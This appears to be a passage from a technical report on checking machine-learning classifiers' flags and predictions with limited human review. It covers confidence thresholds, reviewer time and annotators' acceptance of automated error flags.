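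SUDO doesn't pick out cases from a third class, all of which a classifier with two possible answers gets wrong. In a simulation with a third class, SUDO's scores still correlated strongly with the mix of classes in each interval.

### The time each flag takes

At one minute per signal, a full-time reviewer would need about 133 years to check NNCR's 16 million signals. A company with that many signals has to correct most of the flagged cases automatically or ignore them, so it needs a reliable estimate of the signals' precision.

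A poor threshold can waste reviewers' time even on a small collection. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a prototype that classifies surface defects and sends predictions with a confidence below 0.90 to a person. In a test, it sent 237 of 270 predictions for review, and two of those were wrong. Both errors and only 12 of the correct predictions had a confidence below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught the same errors with 14 reviews. The developers had chosen the threshold during development without a systematic search, but without labels, developers would have no way of knowing that 0.60 was enough.

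The clearest evidence of how people judge flags comes from a system that checks labels written by people. *RE-AD* (2026) reports a month-long trial in which software compared annotators' work with written requirements and flagged possible mistakes. The annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the flagged errors and dismissed the other 18% as false alarms. Because the flags concerned their own work, they may have been too willing or too reluctant to agree. The developers add that the annotators' growing experience and changes to the interface probably affected the rate. They let annotators ignore the flags and continue working because they were concerned about alert fatigue.

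Reviews can also improve the reference pool. In the factory inspection study, an engineer makes one yes-or-no decision per image, and the system uses it to correct the pool. When the pool started with ten good examples of a product, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the performance gap between that small pool and a full one. They significantly improved results for 12 of 15 product categories and harmed none, using 43% of the labelling needed for a complete review. At the study's assumed rate of one image per minute, the work would take 13 to 20 minutes.
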